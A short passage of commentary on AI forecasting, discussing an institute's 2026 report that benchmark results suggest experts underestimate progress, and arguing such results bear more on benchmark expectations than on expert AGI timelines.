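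In a separate 2026 report, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results are good evidence against the experts' expectations for benchmarks, but weaker evidence against their date for AGI. An expert could underestimate how fast models improve at self-contained tasks and still be right about how long they will take to learn everything else.
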